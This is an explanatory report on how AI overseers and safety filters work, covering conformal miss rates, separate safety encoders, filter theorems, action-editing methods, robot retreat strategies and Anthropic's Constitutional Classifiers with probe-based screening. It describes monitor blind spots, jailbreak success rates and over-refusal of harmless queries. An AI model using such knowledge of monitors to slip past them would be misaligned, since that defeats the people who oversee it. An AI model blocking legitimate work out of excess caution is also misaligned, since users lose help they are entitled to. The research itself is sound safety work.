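All three overseers had the promised overall miss rate of about 2%, but the one that used the planner's representation missed 15% of the harmful actions caused by the block. Its overall rate stayed low because the block caused only a small share of the harm. Judged by that rate alone, it would have seemed slightly safer than the overseer with the separate encoder, which missed only 3% of the harmful actions caused by the block.

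The same thing happens in medicine. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) applied conformal calibration to a model that sorts photographs of skin into seven conditions. The model gives a set of possible diagnoses for each photograph, with a guarantee that the sets will contain the right one at a promised rate. The guarantee held overall, but the sets contained the right diagnosis more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma, a dangerous cancer. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audited predictions about Alzheimer's disease and found that the standard method fell short of the promised rate for 44% of high-risk subgroups.

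One remedy is to calibrate separately for each kind of harm. Someone has to think of each kind in advance and have enough examples of it, at least 49 to guarantee a miss rate of no more than 2%. Separate calibration also doesn't give the overseer information it lacks. An overseer that can't see the block could still get its miss rate on block hazards down to 2%, but only by lowering its threshold for everything and refusing many more safe pushes.

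### Why the overseer may need its own representation

The separate encoder did better than the planner's encoder, even though it described each scene with 20 numbers instead of 192, because it had learned which details matter for safety. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training made little difference. The researchers tried only one weighting of the safety labels against the model's other training goals, so giving safety more weight might have worked better.

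The separate encoder wasn't fully independent of the planner, since both used the same camera and the same readings of the ball. A broken camera would have caused errors in both. But the planner's encoder had left out the block, and an overseer with its own encoder didn't have that problem.

Results from other simulated tasks give some support for this. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) built overseers on general-purpose vision models. Training the vision model further for safety reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons. A vision model that earlier work found best on average for controlling robots wasn't consistently the best for overseeing them.

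But safety training didn't always reduce overblocking. In a task where a robot had to put an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl, one vision model's violations fell from 1.28 to 0.42 per episode, and its success rate rose from 34% to 44%. In a driving task, the same model's violations fell from about 49 to 31, but its success rate dropped from 44% to 26%. The driving result looks more like a stricter threshold than better discrimination. Tabbara and colleagues didn't hold the miss rate fixed, so their figures don't show how much each contributed.

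### Having a fact and being able to use it

Giving an overseer exact information about the scene does not necessarily reduce overblocking. Mootz and colleagues also trained the same small classifier on the simulator's record of the ball's position and speed and the block's exact position. At the same 2% miss rate, it refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the overseer that worked from camera images through the separate encoder.

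The gap probably arose because the separate encoder had already turned the raw facts into something close to the answer, such as how soon the ball would hit something, while the other classifier had to learn this from coordinates. The images can't have contained more information about the maze than the simulator's record did. A larger classifier or more training might have closed the gap.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) calls information "usable" if a given model can exploit it. It gives the example of an intercepted, encrypted message, which may contain all of the enemy's plans but is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. Processing data can't add information, as *Data Checklist* (2024) notes, but it can make existing information easier to use.

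The effect in the maze was large. Here are the shares of safe actions that the classifiers refused at different allowed miss rates:

| What the classifier read | 0.2% misses | 2% misses | 10% misses | 20% misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's position and speed only | 84% | 56% | 20% | 8% |
| Planner's representation | 67% | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| Full record from the simulator | 60% | 26% | 9% | 5% |
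| Separate safety encoder | 28% | 16% | 7% | 4% |

Judging by the paired scenes, the planner's representation contained almost no information about the block. A classifier that used it still refused only 30% of safe actions at the 2% level, compared with 56% for one that had only the ball's position and speed. Most of that improvement must have come from putting information about the ball and the walls into a form the classifier could use more easily.

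Of the four kinds of competence, the full record gives an overseer knowledge of the situation, but using the record takes some of the skill needed to do the task.

An overseer gains the most from knowing more when the harm is so bad that it may miss almost no harmful actions. If it may miss one harmful action in five, all four classifiers refuse under a tenth of safe actions, and the separate encoder is hardly worth using. If it may miss only one in 500, the separate encoder refuses 28% of safe actions and the next best classifier refuses 60%.

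## When a safety filter can ignore the task

An overseer with enough information about the situation may not need information about the task's value. The strongest support for this is a theorem by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025). Safety filters are overseers in control systems that check each action an agent proposes and replace the unsafe ones. The theorem shows that, under some strong assumptions, an agent can learn to perform as well as any safe agent could, even if the filter has no information about the task.

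### The perfect filter

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the theorem, the agent's world is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each action in each state. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

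The failure set contains every state that counts as a failure, such as a car touching a wall, and the agent must never enter it. An agent can be outside the set and already be unable to avoid entering it later. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an object on a line that must stay between positions −1 and 1 and can't accelerate or brake at a rate above 1. At speed v, it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop. If it is moving right at speed 1, it can stop in time from position 0.5, but not from 0.6.

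The largest safe set contains every state from which some way of acting is certain to avoid failure forever. In the example, an object at position p moving right at speed v is in this set if p + v²/2 is at most 1. A perfect filter allows any action that is certain to keep the agent in the set and replaces any other action with one that is. In the example, the filter does not intervene until the last moment when full braking can still prevent failure.

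### Why the filter costs nothing in the end

Suppose an agent can go left, straight on or right. Going right would earn the most, but it leads to failure, so the filter sends the agent straight on.

| Agent proposes | Agent actually goes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 5 |
| Straight on | Straight on | 3 |
| Right (would have earned 9) | Straight on | 3 |

The filter picked the worse of the two safe replacements because it has no information about how much each one earns. That stops mattering once the agent learns to propose going left, which earns 5, the most of any safe action.

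The same reasoning works over many steps. Write W(s) for the most reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, and φ(s, a) for what the filter does when the agent proposes action a. Then

W(s) = max over a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × (average of W over the next states) ]

As a runs through all the actions, φ(s, a) runs through all the safe actions and no others. The equation is therefore the same as for an agent that can choose only safe actions. It has just one solution if rewards are bounded, so the best policy under the filter earns exactly as much as the best safe policy. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

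By the theorem, an agent that starts in the safe set also stays safe throughout training, whatever it tries. A learning algorithm guaranteed to converge to a good policy in ordinary decision processes will still do so with the filter in place.

The perfect filter has a threshold of zero, but it avoids blocking nearly everything because some actions carry no risk and it can identify all of them.

A safety filter needs information about which states count as failure, what state the agent is in, and where each action might lead. It also needs to be able to keep the agent out of failure states. But it doesn't need information about the agent's goal or the reason for it, so the same filter works for any number of tasks if the failure set and the dynamics (how actions change the state) stay the same.

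The theorem compares the agent only with other safe agents, so it doesn't show that safety never reduces reward. In the example of the object on a line, the reward was highest outside the permitted range. The best safe controller scored −219, while one with a badly set filter broke the limit every time and scored −187. Defining a failure set means deciding that no task justifies a failure.

### Tests with a simulated car

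Oh and colleagues tested their theorem with a small simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed spot without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earned more reward for driving fast along the edge of a circle, but had to stay inside a wall.

Exact methods for finding the largest safe set don't work beyond about six continuous variables, and the car has at least 40 sensor readings. The researchers therefore trained a safety policy solely to avoid failure and built two filters around it. The value-based filter used a learned estimate of whether the car was safe. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the safety policy, and allowed the action only if the simulated car came safely to rest.

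Two agents without a filter served as baselines. One used soft actor-critic (SAC), an ordinary learning algorithm, and its episode ended if it broke a rule. The other used constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected penalty for violations. Each method ran with five random seeds.

The car never broke a rule with the rollout-based filter, and with the value-based filter it did so less often than either unfiltered agent. On the Goal task, both filtered agents did at least as well as SAC, while CPO needed much more training to catch up. On the Circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter earned clearly more reward than the rest and learned faster, probably because it wasted less time on crashes.

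The violation counts don't include violations during the safety policy's training, which took 2 million steps in the simulator, compared with 100,000 or 150,000 for the tasks. The researchers also tried several safety margins for the value-based filter and kept the one with the highest reward and fewest violations, which was 0.4 for Goal and 0.1 for Circle. So when the filter was imperfect, its designers used some information about the task.

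### If some risk is acceptable

The theorem assumes that the acceptable probability of harm is exactly zero. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when some risk is allowed. At zero risk, a filter can keep every agent safe without ever interfering with an agent that was already safe. For any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, the paper proves that no filter can do both in every decision process.

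In their counterexample, a coin flip sends an agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a risky one that always ends in failure. The probability of failure may not exceed 50%. An agent that takes the risky action in only one room fails half the time, which is within the limit, but an agent that would take it in both rooms always fails.

The filter observes an agent in room 1 about to take the risk, but can't observe what the agent would have done in room 2. If the filter blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that takes the risk only in room 1, even though that behavior is acceptable. If it allows the action, it has to block the risky action in room 2, and so interferes with an agent that takes the risk only there.

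The filter can allow the risk in one room but not both, so it matters which risk is worth more. If the risky action earns 100 in room 1 and 1 in room 2, allowing it only in room 2 loses nearly all of the benefit. Heck and colleagues encounter this problem when they build filters by adding permitted choices one at a time, because adding less useful choices early can make it impossible to add more useful ones later.

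An overseer can still look for the best plan within a risk limit, which is a different aim from leaving every acceptable plan alone. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines this optimization problem and offers a framework with guarantees of both safety and optimality.

Requiring zero risk doesn't solve the problem if every action carries a little risk. A car on a public road, for example, may have no action that guarantees it will never crash, in which case the largest safe set is empty.

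### If the filter has to learn what is safe

A perfect filter needs the true safe set. A filter whose set is too small blocks safe actions, possibly including the best one, while one whose set is too large lets the agent enter states it cannot recover from. Overlap between safe and unsafe cases makes some of these errors unavoidable.

The safe set also depends on what the designer assumes about other people. In *Safety with Agency*, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025) built a filter for a car-racing simulator. If they had assumed a hostile opponent, the filter would have made overtaking impossible, because a hostile driver can always swerve into a car alongside. They instead treated the opponent as an ordinary part of the environment and gave up any absolute guarantee against collisions. They did this partly because there would otherwise be no race, which is a judgement about the task.

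Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to a perfect version of their filter, but say that the result is "not a guarantee for the deployed controller", because the real filter is learned and only approximates the perfect one. The learned filter still did well in a simulation where a humanoid robot with 29 joints had to walk without entering areas reserved for people. Without a filter, the robot stayed out of those areas in only 80% of runs. With the filter, it stayed out in 99.95% of 4,096 runs and kept 97% of the reward it had earned without one. About two runs were still unsafe, and whether that is acceptable depends on how bad they are.

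Sometimes no safe action exists, such as when someone pushes the robot hard towards a person. The definition of a perfect filter doesn't cover this case. The learned filter then minimizes predicted harm, so the robot gives up its balance and falls away from the protected area. The designers didn't count a fall as a failure because they were concerned with protecting people.

### If the agent trained without the filter

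An agent trained without a filter may keep proposing the same forbidden action while the filter keeps overriding it, which produces jerky movement called chattering. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) studied this with a simulated drone that had to follow a figure-eight slightly larger than its permitted space. The highest possible reward was 250.

| How the agent trained | Reward with filter | Reward without filter | Jerkiness with filter |
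|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 |
| No filter, small penalty for violations | 210 | 222 | 4.7 |
| Filter, penalty for corrections, safe starts | 214 | 31 | 7.5 |

Training with the filter gave the best reward, but just penalising violations achieved most of the gain, with smoother flight. The agent trained with the filter also came to depend on it, and its reward collapsed to 31 without the filter. Multiplying the penalty for each correction by ten prevented the collapse but slightly reduced the reward with the filter on.

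The effect can be much bigger. On a version of the Circle task, Zhang and colleagues found that reward fell from 19.2 to 9.0 when the agent didn't train through the filter. A new agent that trained with the finished filter reached 18.5, which supports the claim that a filter can be built once and reused.

Even training with the filter can be slow, since the theorem covers only where learning ends up, not how long it takes. Suppose the filter limits steering to 10 degrees and the best angle is 5. An agent that proposes 30 degrees gets the same result as one that proposes 50, so it can't tell that 30 is closer to the right answer. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, but too large a penalty made the agent much worse at balancing a pendulum.

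People can't train for 100,000 steps before they use a filter. In the racing simulator study by Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 29 of the 83 drivers had a filter that took over only at the last moment, as a perfect filter does. They felt less in control than in their earlier unassisted session. A filter that stepped in more often but made smaller changes had no significant effect on drivers' sense of control compared with no filter.

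### Which overseers can ignore the task

A perfect filter is a good model for overseers that enforce a clear physical or digital limit, such as a device that keeps a robot arm out of a marked area or a program that confines a coding agent to one folder. The overseer can detect how close the agent is to the limit and predict which actions would cross it. If the overseer blocks an action, the agent can usually find another way to do its work.

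*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to language-model agents by defining failure as an outcome, such as a crash or an overspent budget, instead of as forbidden text. In a shopping test, the filter had to get a cart under $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. It succeeded with 7 of 8 starting carts, compared with 5 of 8 for the same small model without the safety training. But the test counted any cart under $50 as a success, even if the filter had removed an item the shopper urgently needed.

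Pandya and colleagues note that their method needs a fixed definition of harm and a simulator that reliably shows whether an action leads to it. The branch cleanup has neither, since no simulator can show whether a customer is waiting for a repair. But engineers can sometimes change the work to make the overseer's job easier. If the server keeps a copy of every deleted branch for a month, the overseer can allow most deletions and concentrate on protecting the copies.

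Text is much further from the theorem's assumptions, because the harm often depends on the reader's purpose. A nurse, a worried parent and a poisoner might all ask what dose of a medicine is lethal. The overseer can't tell which of them is asking or simulate what they will do with the answer, so an overseer that accepted no risk would have to refuse all three. A simulated car can learn to work around a filter's refusals, but the nurse may have no other safe way to get the answer. If the overseer accepts some risk, it needs to know how useful the answer is.

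## Replacing an unsafe action without ruining the task

Some overseers change an unsafe action instead of refusing it, as a driving instructor does by nudging the wheel. They then have to choose which safe action to use instead. A perfect filter can choose any of them, because the agent eventually learns to propose something better. A human driver may not learn this, and a robot that has finished training can't, so a poor replacement can keep spoiling the task.

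Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, note that most filters choose the safe action closest to the proposed one. If an action is a list of numbers, such as how far to turn the wheel and how hard to press the pedal, the distance between two actions is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Computing this requires no knowledge of the task. A filter could instead compare safe actions by how much reward each replacement is likely to lose, but this requires an estimate of how much reward each action would lead to.

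### Close in distance, far apart in worth

Suppose a racing car is heading for an obstacle near the right edge of the track. Steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the agent proposes 0.1. Any steering between −0.5 and 0.4 hits the obstacle. Passing it on the right means leaving the track and missing some of the reward, while passing it on the left loses only a little time.

| Steering | Distance from proposal | Expected reward | Hits the obstacle? |
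|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (proposed) | 0 | 100 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 60 | No |
| −0.5 | 0.6 | 95 | No |

An overseer that minimises distance from the agent's proposed action steers to 0.4 and loses 40 in expected reward. One that minimises lost reward steers to −0.5, which is twice as far from the proposed action but loses only 5.

The same thing happens with commands, as when the one extra character in "release-1*" adds release-10 and release-11 to a deletion.

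Distance from the original action is a reasonable guide to how a replacement will affect the task only when the edit is small and the reward changes smoothly. It is a poor guide at the edge of a track, for example, where a slight change has a big effect.

### An editor that counts the lost reward

Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, built an overseer that measures edits by their cost to the task. Their system, SEditor, has two learned policies. The utility maximizer proposes an action with no regard for safety, and the safety editor adjusts it. The editor learns to make this quantity as large as possible:

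λ Q_c(s, a) − max(0, Q(s, â) − Q(s, a))

- s is the current state, such as the car's position and speed.
- â is the proposed action, and a is the action after editing.
- Q(s, a) is the total task reward to expect from taking action a in state s and then carrying on with both policies. Later rewards count for less.
- Q_c(s, a) is the same kind of total for safety. Each violation counts as −1, so the total is 0 if no violations are likely and negative otherwise.
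- λ is the weight on safety.

The "max" term penalizes the editor for any task reward its edit loses, but doesn't reward it for improving on the proposal. If the edit loses no task reward, the editor's objective depends only on safety.

In the racing example, suppose λ is 50 and a collision counts as one violation. The proposed action scores −50, steering to 0.4 scores −40 and steering to −0.5 scores −5, so the editor chooses −0.5. If λ were 3, the proposed action would score −3 and the editor would let the car hit the obstacle.

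The designer sets a permitted rate of violations instead of choosing λ directly. Training then raises λ when the violation rate is above the limit and lowers it when the rate is below. The limit resembles the cap on misses in Neyman-Pearson classification, except that training only pushes the rate toward the limit and doesn't guarantee meeting it.

The utility maximizer trains only on task reward, but that reward is for the edited action, so the maximizer can learn to propose actions that still work after editing. The editor outputs an adjustment that the system adds to the proposal. An adjustment of zero leaves a safe action unchanged, and a large enough adjustment replaces the proposal entirely.

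Yu and colleagues tested SEditor on 14 simulated tasks, with nine random seeds for each. In 12 Safety Gym tasks, a small robot had to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without touching obstacles. In the other two, a car had to complete a racetrack, either without leaving it or without hitting obstacles on it. The limit was one violation per 2,000 steps, a fiftieth of the rate in the original Safety Gym experiments. The agents had no prior information about which states were unsafe, so they had to learn this by entering them during training.

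Each method's score was its task performance divided by that of an agent trained without safety rules. If a method exceeded the violation limit, its score was reduced in proportion, so committing violations at twice the permitted rate halved the score. SEditor averaged 1.10. The best of the other methods, which used a single policy with a network twice the usual size to handle both reward and safety, averaged 0.67.

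A score above 1 means that SEditor did better than the agent with no safety rules. This was possible in the race where leaving the track was a violation, because the unrestricted car often drove off and got lost.

Part of SEditor's lead over the single policy came from learning faster. After twice the standard amount of training on the 12 Safety Gym tasks, SEditor scored 1.04 and the single policy scored 0.89. The gap was much wider on the racing task with obstacles, where SEditor scored 0.57 and the single policy scored 0.08 after the standard amount of training.

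### When plain distance is good enough

These scores don't show whether the editor needed estimates of the actions' value, because SEditor also differs from the single policy in other ways. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained a second version of SEditor that measured each edit only by the distance between the original and edited actions.

In Safety Gym, the distance version of SEditor did about as well as the original, so most of SEditor's advantage there must have come from splitting the work between two policies. On the racing tasks, the distance version earned much less reward, and with obstacles on the track the car hardly learned at all.

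The size of the edits probably explains the difference. Most edits were close to zero on one Safety Gym task, but in the race with obstacles, the editor often pushed the controls to their limits.

A recorded race shows why the distance between the original and edited actions was misleading. At one point the car had just returned to the track and had an obstacle in front of it. The utility maximizer steered left and the editor steered right, a big change that did not reduce expected reward. Later the car was at the very edge of the track, where turning slightly less sharply put the next reward at risk. An editor that minimises distance would favour the second edit over the first, even though only the second threatened the reward.

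In a second ablation, the editor produced a whole new action instead of adjusting the agent's proposal. This had the opposite pattern of results, clearly hurting performance in Safety Gym but making little difference in racing. Starting from the agent's proposal helps most when the proposal is nearly right.

Lin and Xu offer a compromise, which is to keep measuring distance but give more weight to the changes that matter most to the task. Their weights come from the curvature of the task value, meaning how sharply it falls as the action moves away from the agent's preferred one. Near that action, the lost value is roughly

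½ × curvature × (size of change)²

Suppose the curvature is 100 for steering and 1 for throttle, and the overseer can make an action safe by changing either the steering by 0.1 or the throttle by 0.5. A filter that minimises plain distance would change the steering, because that change is smaller. But the steering change lowers task value by about 0.5, while the throttle change lowers it by about 0.125, so the weighted filter reduces the throttle.

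If this formula describes the task value exactly, the weighted filter always finds the best safe action. Searching all the safe actions for the most valuable one can be too slow for real-time control, and the weighted filter is much faster. In a simulation, a quadrotor drone followed its intended path around obstacles more closely with the weighted filter than with a plain-distance filter.

But this weighting wouldn't help the racing car in the first example. With only one control, a weight scales the penalty for every change by the same factor, so it can't favor left over right, and the filter would still steer to 0.4. To choose the left side, the overseer has to know something about what lies on each side of the obstacle, which it can't learn from the curvature at the proposed action.

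### Staying close to what a driver wants

Choosing the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed is easier to justify when the agent is a person. A driver's steering is evidence of what the driver wants, and the overseer may have no better evidence. An overseer that judged actions only by lap time would misjudge a driver practising a difficult overtaking move.

Oh and colleagues' racing-driver filter follows this approach. It chooses the safe action closest to the driver's own, using a learned estimate of the car's safety margin. No single step may use more than 30% of the remaining margin, so the filter starts with gentle corrections before the danger is acute. They compared it with the last-moment filter from the previous section, which hands control to a policy that optimizes only for safety.

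Every driver began with five unassisted minutes on a simulated Silverstone circuit. For the next ten minutes, 29 drivers had the closest-action filter, 29 had the last-moment filter and 25 had no help. All of them knew only that they might receive help. They then drove unassisted for another five minutes.

| | Closest-action filter | Last-moment filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with a correction | 30.3% | 19.7% |
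| Average size of correction | 0.184 | 0.305 |

Drivers with the closest-action filter had almost no accidents, significantly fewer than the unassisted group. They also had fewer than drivers with the last-moment filter, but not by a statistically significant margin. They were more satisfied than either other group, and they felt more in control and found the drive smoother than drivers with the last-moment filter. Counting interventions would therefore have been a bad way to judge the two filters, since drivers preferred the one that intervened more often.

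The filters differ in when they step in and what they do, so the study can't show how much of the preference came from staying close to the driver's action. It also gives little evidence that closeness helps the task. Lap times were slightly but not significantly better with the closest-action filter. Both assisted groups then slowed down in the final session, while the unassisted group kept improving. This might be a sign of reliance on the filter, but these differences weren't significant either.

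### Moving back, holding still or staying close

A robot with a fixed plan can get stuck if the overseer keeps making the smallest safe change. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested filters that take instructions such as "avoid the milk box". When the robot's action was unsafe, the filter sampled alternatives and chose the closest one that passed its safety check. The robot's own controller headed straight for its goal and ignored obstacles, so the robot tended to jitter in front of them.

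In a task that involved moving a block past obstacles, the filter cut the share of runs with a collision from 76% to 46%, but the success rate fell from 100% to 60%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 48%, and the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to 9%. This version of the filter was given the exact position of every object, so errors in locating objects can't explain the losses.

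Zhang and colleagues point out that the smallest change to an action now isn't necessarily the best for the rest of the task. They still measure the change by plain distance, but they train the agent through the filter, as SEditor also does. An overseer that has to work with a finished agent doesn't have that option.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, compared what an overseer can do with such an agent. In their simulation, a robot arm carried an object past the two terminals of a charged battery. A metal object close to both terminals could cause a short circuit, so they counted a hazard whenever the object came within 20 millimetres of both. They tested four responses to an unsafe action:

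- Holding cancels the movement.
- Retreat moves the object away from the danger.
- Barrier projection looks for a small correction to the proposed movement.
- Sampled search tries a fixed list of alternatives, starting with those nearest the proposal, and takes the first that passes.

Here are the results for one version of the safety rule, with 192 runs for each response:

| Response | Task success | Runs with a hazard | Steps with an intervention |
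|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45% | 27% | – |
| Holding | 15% | 4% | 21% |
| Retreat | 43% | 2% | 2% |
| Barrier projection | 47% | 14% | 2% |
| Sampled search | 50% | 22% | 4% |

Holding still ruined the task and was no safer than retreating. The robot probably kept proposing much the same movement from the same position, which would explain why the filter intervened in a fifth of all steps. Retreating let the robot approach from somewhere else.

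The two responses that stayed close to the proposal left the object near the edge of the danger zone, where another small movement could push it in. Their success rates were slightly higher than retreat's, but not significantly so. Even if the gains are real, sampled search completes about 7 more tasks per 100 runs than retreat but also has about 20 more runs with a hazard. That is worthwhile only if a hazard does less than about a third as much harm as a completed task does good, which seems unlikely for a charged battery.

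When the researchers moved the battery to a new position for each run, retreat still succeeded more often than holding, in 70% of runs compared with 54%. Sampled search succeeded in 75%. It led to hazards in 5 of 192 runs, compared with 1 for retreat, so staying close was less dangerous in this setup. With a second robot policy, retreat reduced hazards while the other three responses left them unchanged.

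An overseer that makes the agent retreat can preserve much of a task without estimating the task's value, provided there is somewhere safe to retreat to and the agent can carry on from there. A car at racing speed may have no such place. Retreat also requires knowledge of the situation, particularly the size of the carried object and the position of the terminals. When the object size given to the filter had a typical error of 10 millimetres, hazards under one version of the rule rose from about 2% to 12%.

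### Errors in the estimate of task value

If an editor relies on an estimate of task value, errors in that estimate can affect which action it chooses. These errors matter more if they can make the editor choose an unsafe action than if they can only make it choose a less useful safe one.

Lin and Xu keep the two apart. Their filter considers only actions that pass a safety check and uses task value to choose among them. Their safety proof therefore holds however wrong the value estimate is, as long as the check itself is right. (Their drone simulation was less strict, since it let the filter relax the safety constraint a little.)

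Suppose an editor of this kind wrongly values passing the obstacle on the left at 50 instead of 95. It goes right and loses 40, the same loss as choosing by distance alone, and the car still avoids the obstacle.

SEditor is more vulnerable to errors in estimated task value because it adds safety and task value together. Suppose λ is 50 and SEditor overestimates the proposed action's task value as 150 instead of 100. Steering to −0.5 then appears to lose 55, more than the collision penalty of 50, so the editor keeps the proposed action and the car crashes. Training can raise λ, but only after enough collisions.

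This kind of mistake may be fairly common, because the utility maximizer learns to choose actions with a high Q and the editor uses the same Q. The maximizer will therefore tend to propose actions whose value Q overestimates, so editing them will seem to hurt the task more than it does. A later section discusses shared errors more generally.

A filter that measures its edits by plain distance can still trade safety for a smaller edit. The filter that Zhang and colleagues built learns to balance the size of its edit against a penalty for predicted harm. In the task with an object on a line, 100% of runs were safe at the usual maximum penalty. Halving the penalty gave little warning of trouble, with 99.99% of runs still safe, but at a quarter of the usual value only 0.01% were.

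A separate safety check is only as reliable as its safety estimate, and the more actions an overseer tries, the more likely it is that an unsafe one passes by mistake. Oh and colleagues found that searching the whole range of controls for the closest safe action gave poor safety in practice. They instead searched only between the driver's action and the one that their safety policy recommended. Estimates of task value have the same problem, since the action with the highest estimate out of thousands is likely to be one whose value is overestimated.

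Lin and Xu also put a limit on how much task value an inaccurate estimate can cost. Compared with the best safe action, their filter loses at most

L D³ / (3μ³) + G √(2ρ) D / μ²

Here D is how far the edits can reach in weighted distance, μ² is the smallest curvature, L is how quickly the curvature can change, and G is the steepest slope of the task value. ρ is the error in the estimated curvature and must be smaller than μ². The first term remains even with a perfect estimate, because real task values don't follow the simple formula exactly. The second term comes from estimation error. Because of the square root, reducing that term to a tenth requires reducing the error to a hundredth.

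Plain distance avoids this term but assumes that equal changes in any direction affect the task equally. In the race with obstacles, that assumption was bad enough to stop the car from learning. An estimate of task value only has to be better than that assumption, and it can be quite rough if the overseer uses it to rank a few actions that have already passed a separate safety check. In the racing example, the editor picks the correct side of the obstacle as long as it rates the left above the right, even if both estimates are 30 points too high.

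## Content classifiers and what they know about the subject

A content classifier is an overseer that reads users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies, and blocks anything that breaks its rules. It usually has only the text to judge from.

This creates difficulties in dual-use fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help or harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can't make without growing the germ the vaccines protect against.

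A content classifier that understands biology can avoid wrongly blocking a question about why tall giraffes survive when food is scarce, because it can recognize that the answer is no use to an attacker. But knowing more biology won't help it determine whether a nurse or a poisoner is asking about a lethal dose, because that requires some fact about the person asking.

### Turning written rules into a classifier

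Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the chatbot may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives college chemistry homework as an example of what to allow and the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, as an example of what to block. The company generates artificial conversations from the rules and trains a model to sort them. The classifier's knowledge of harm comes from those rules and conversations and from the model's earlier training.

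The first generation, from 2025, used one classifier to check the user's question and another to check the chatbot's answer. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It also used 23.7% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of queries.

The second generation, from January 2026, replaced these with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the question and answer together as the chatbot writes. For example, a list of the symptoms of nerve gas poisoning looks less worrying in answer to a question about training ambulance crews. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

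| | Question and answer read separately | Answer read with its question |
|---|---|---|
| Queries refused in real use | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Serious failures per 1,000 attack attempts | 0.019 | 0.009 |

Refusals and serious failures both fell by about half, which is consistent with better discrimination. For the exchange classifier, the researchers gave the existing question classifier the answers as well, without training it specially for the new task.

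This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context. The old design used a smaller model to judge answers, so the new one had a more capable model as well as more context. The two systems also guarded different chatbots, whose users may have asked different things.

The failure rates are uncertain too, because testers found only 13 serious failures in the old system and 2 in the new one, which they attacked about a third as often. If the two systems were equally robust, a difference at least this large in the new one's favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The small test of agent actions described earlier isolates the effect of context better, because it used the same model with and without the full situation, but it didn't involve chatbot answers.

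### Asking a stronger classifier about doubtful cases

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues added a cheaper classifier that screens every exchange first and passes suspicious ones to the stronger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing power but doesn't refuse anyone, so that stage can flag exchanges on fairly weak evidence.

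In the final version, the first stage is a probe. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes. A probe is a simple formula that turns those numbers into an estimate of harm:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The formula multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. The function σ then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The chatbot computes x anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

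A single odd word could set off the probe. To make only a run of suspicious text count, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over 16 tokens during training. They also penalise it heavily for confident false alarms, because a single alarm cuts off the rest of an answer. They barely penalise it for calling the opening of a conversation harmless when the harm comes only later.

The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final decision weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. The system refuses 0.05% of queries, so fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe flags end in a refusal.

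The probe would not have worked well on its own. The researchers set it and the Haiku classifier to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The probe caught nearly as many jailbreaks as the classifier, but it flagged more harmless science questions. Two overseers with the same average rate of wrong blocks can therefore block scientists' harmless questions at quite different rates.

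The probe also depends on the chatbot's own representation of the conversation, and in the maze experiment a representation taken from the planner left out the obstacle. But the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's scores than another external classifier's did, and the probe and the Haiku classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone.

### What the 0.05% measures

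The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment on real traffic to the chatbot Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system's decisions are normally recorded without affecting users. Cunningham and colleagues define the figure as the share of all queries refused, including any that should have been refused, while Anthropic's summary describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The difference hardly matters if harmful queries are rare, since wrong blocks can't exceed 0.05% of all queries under either definition.

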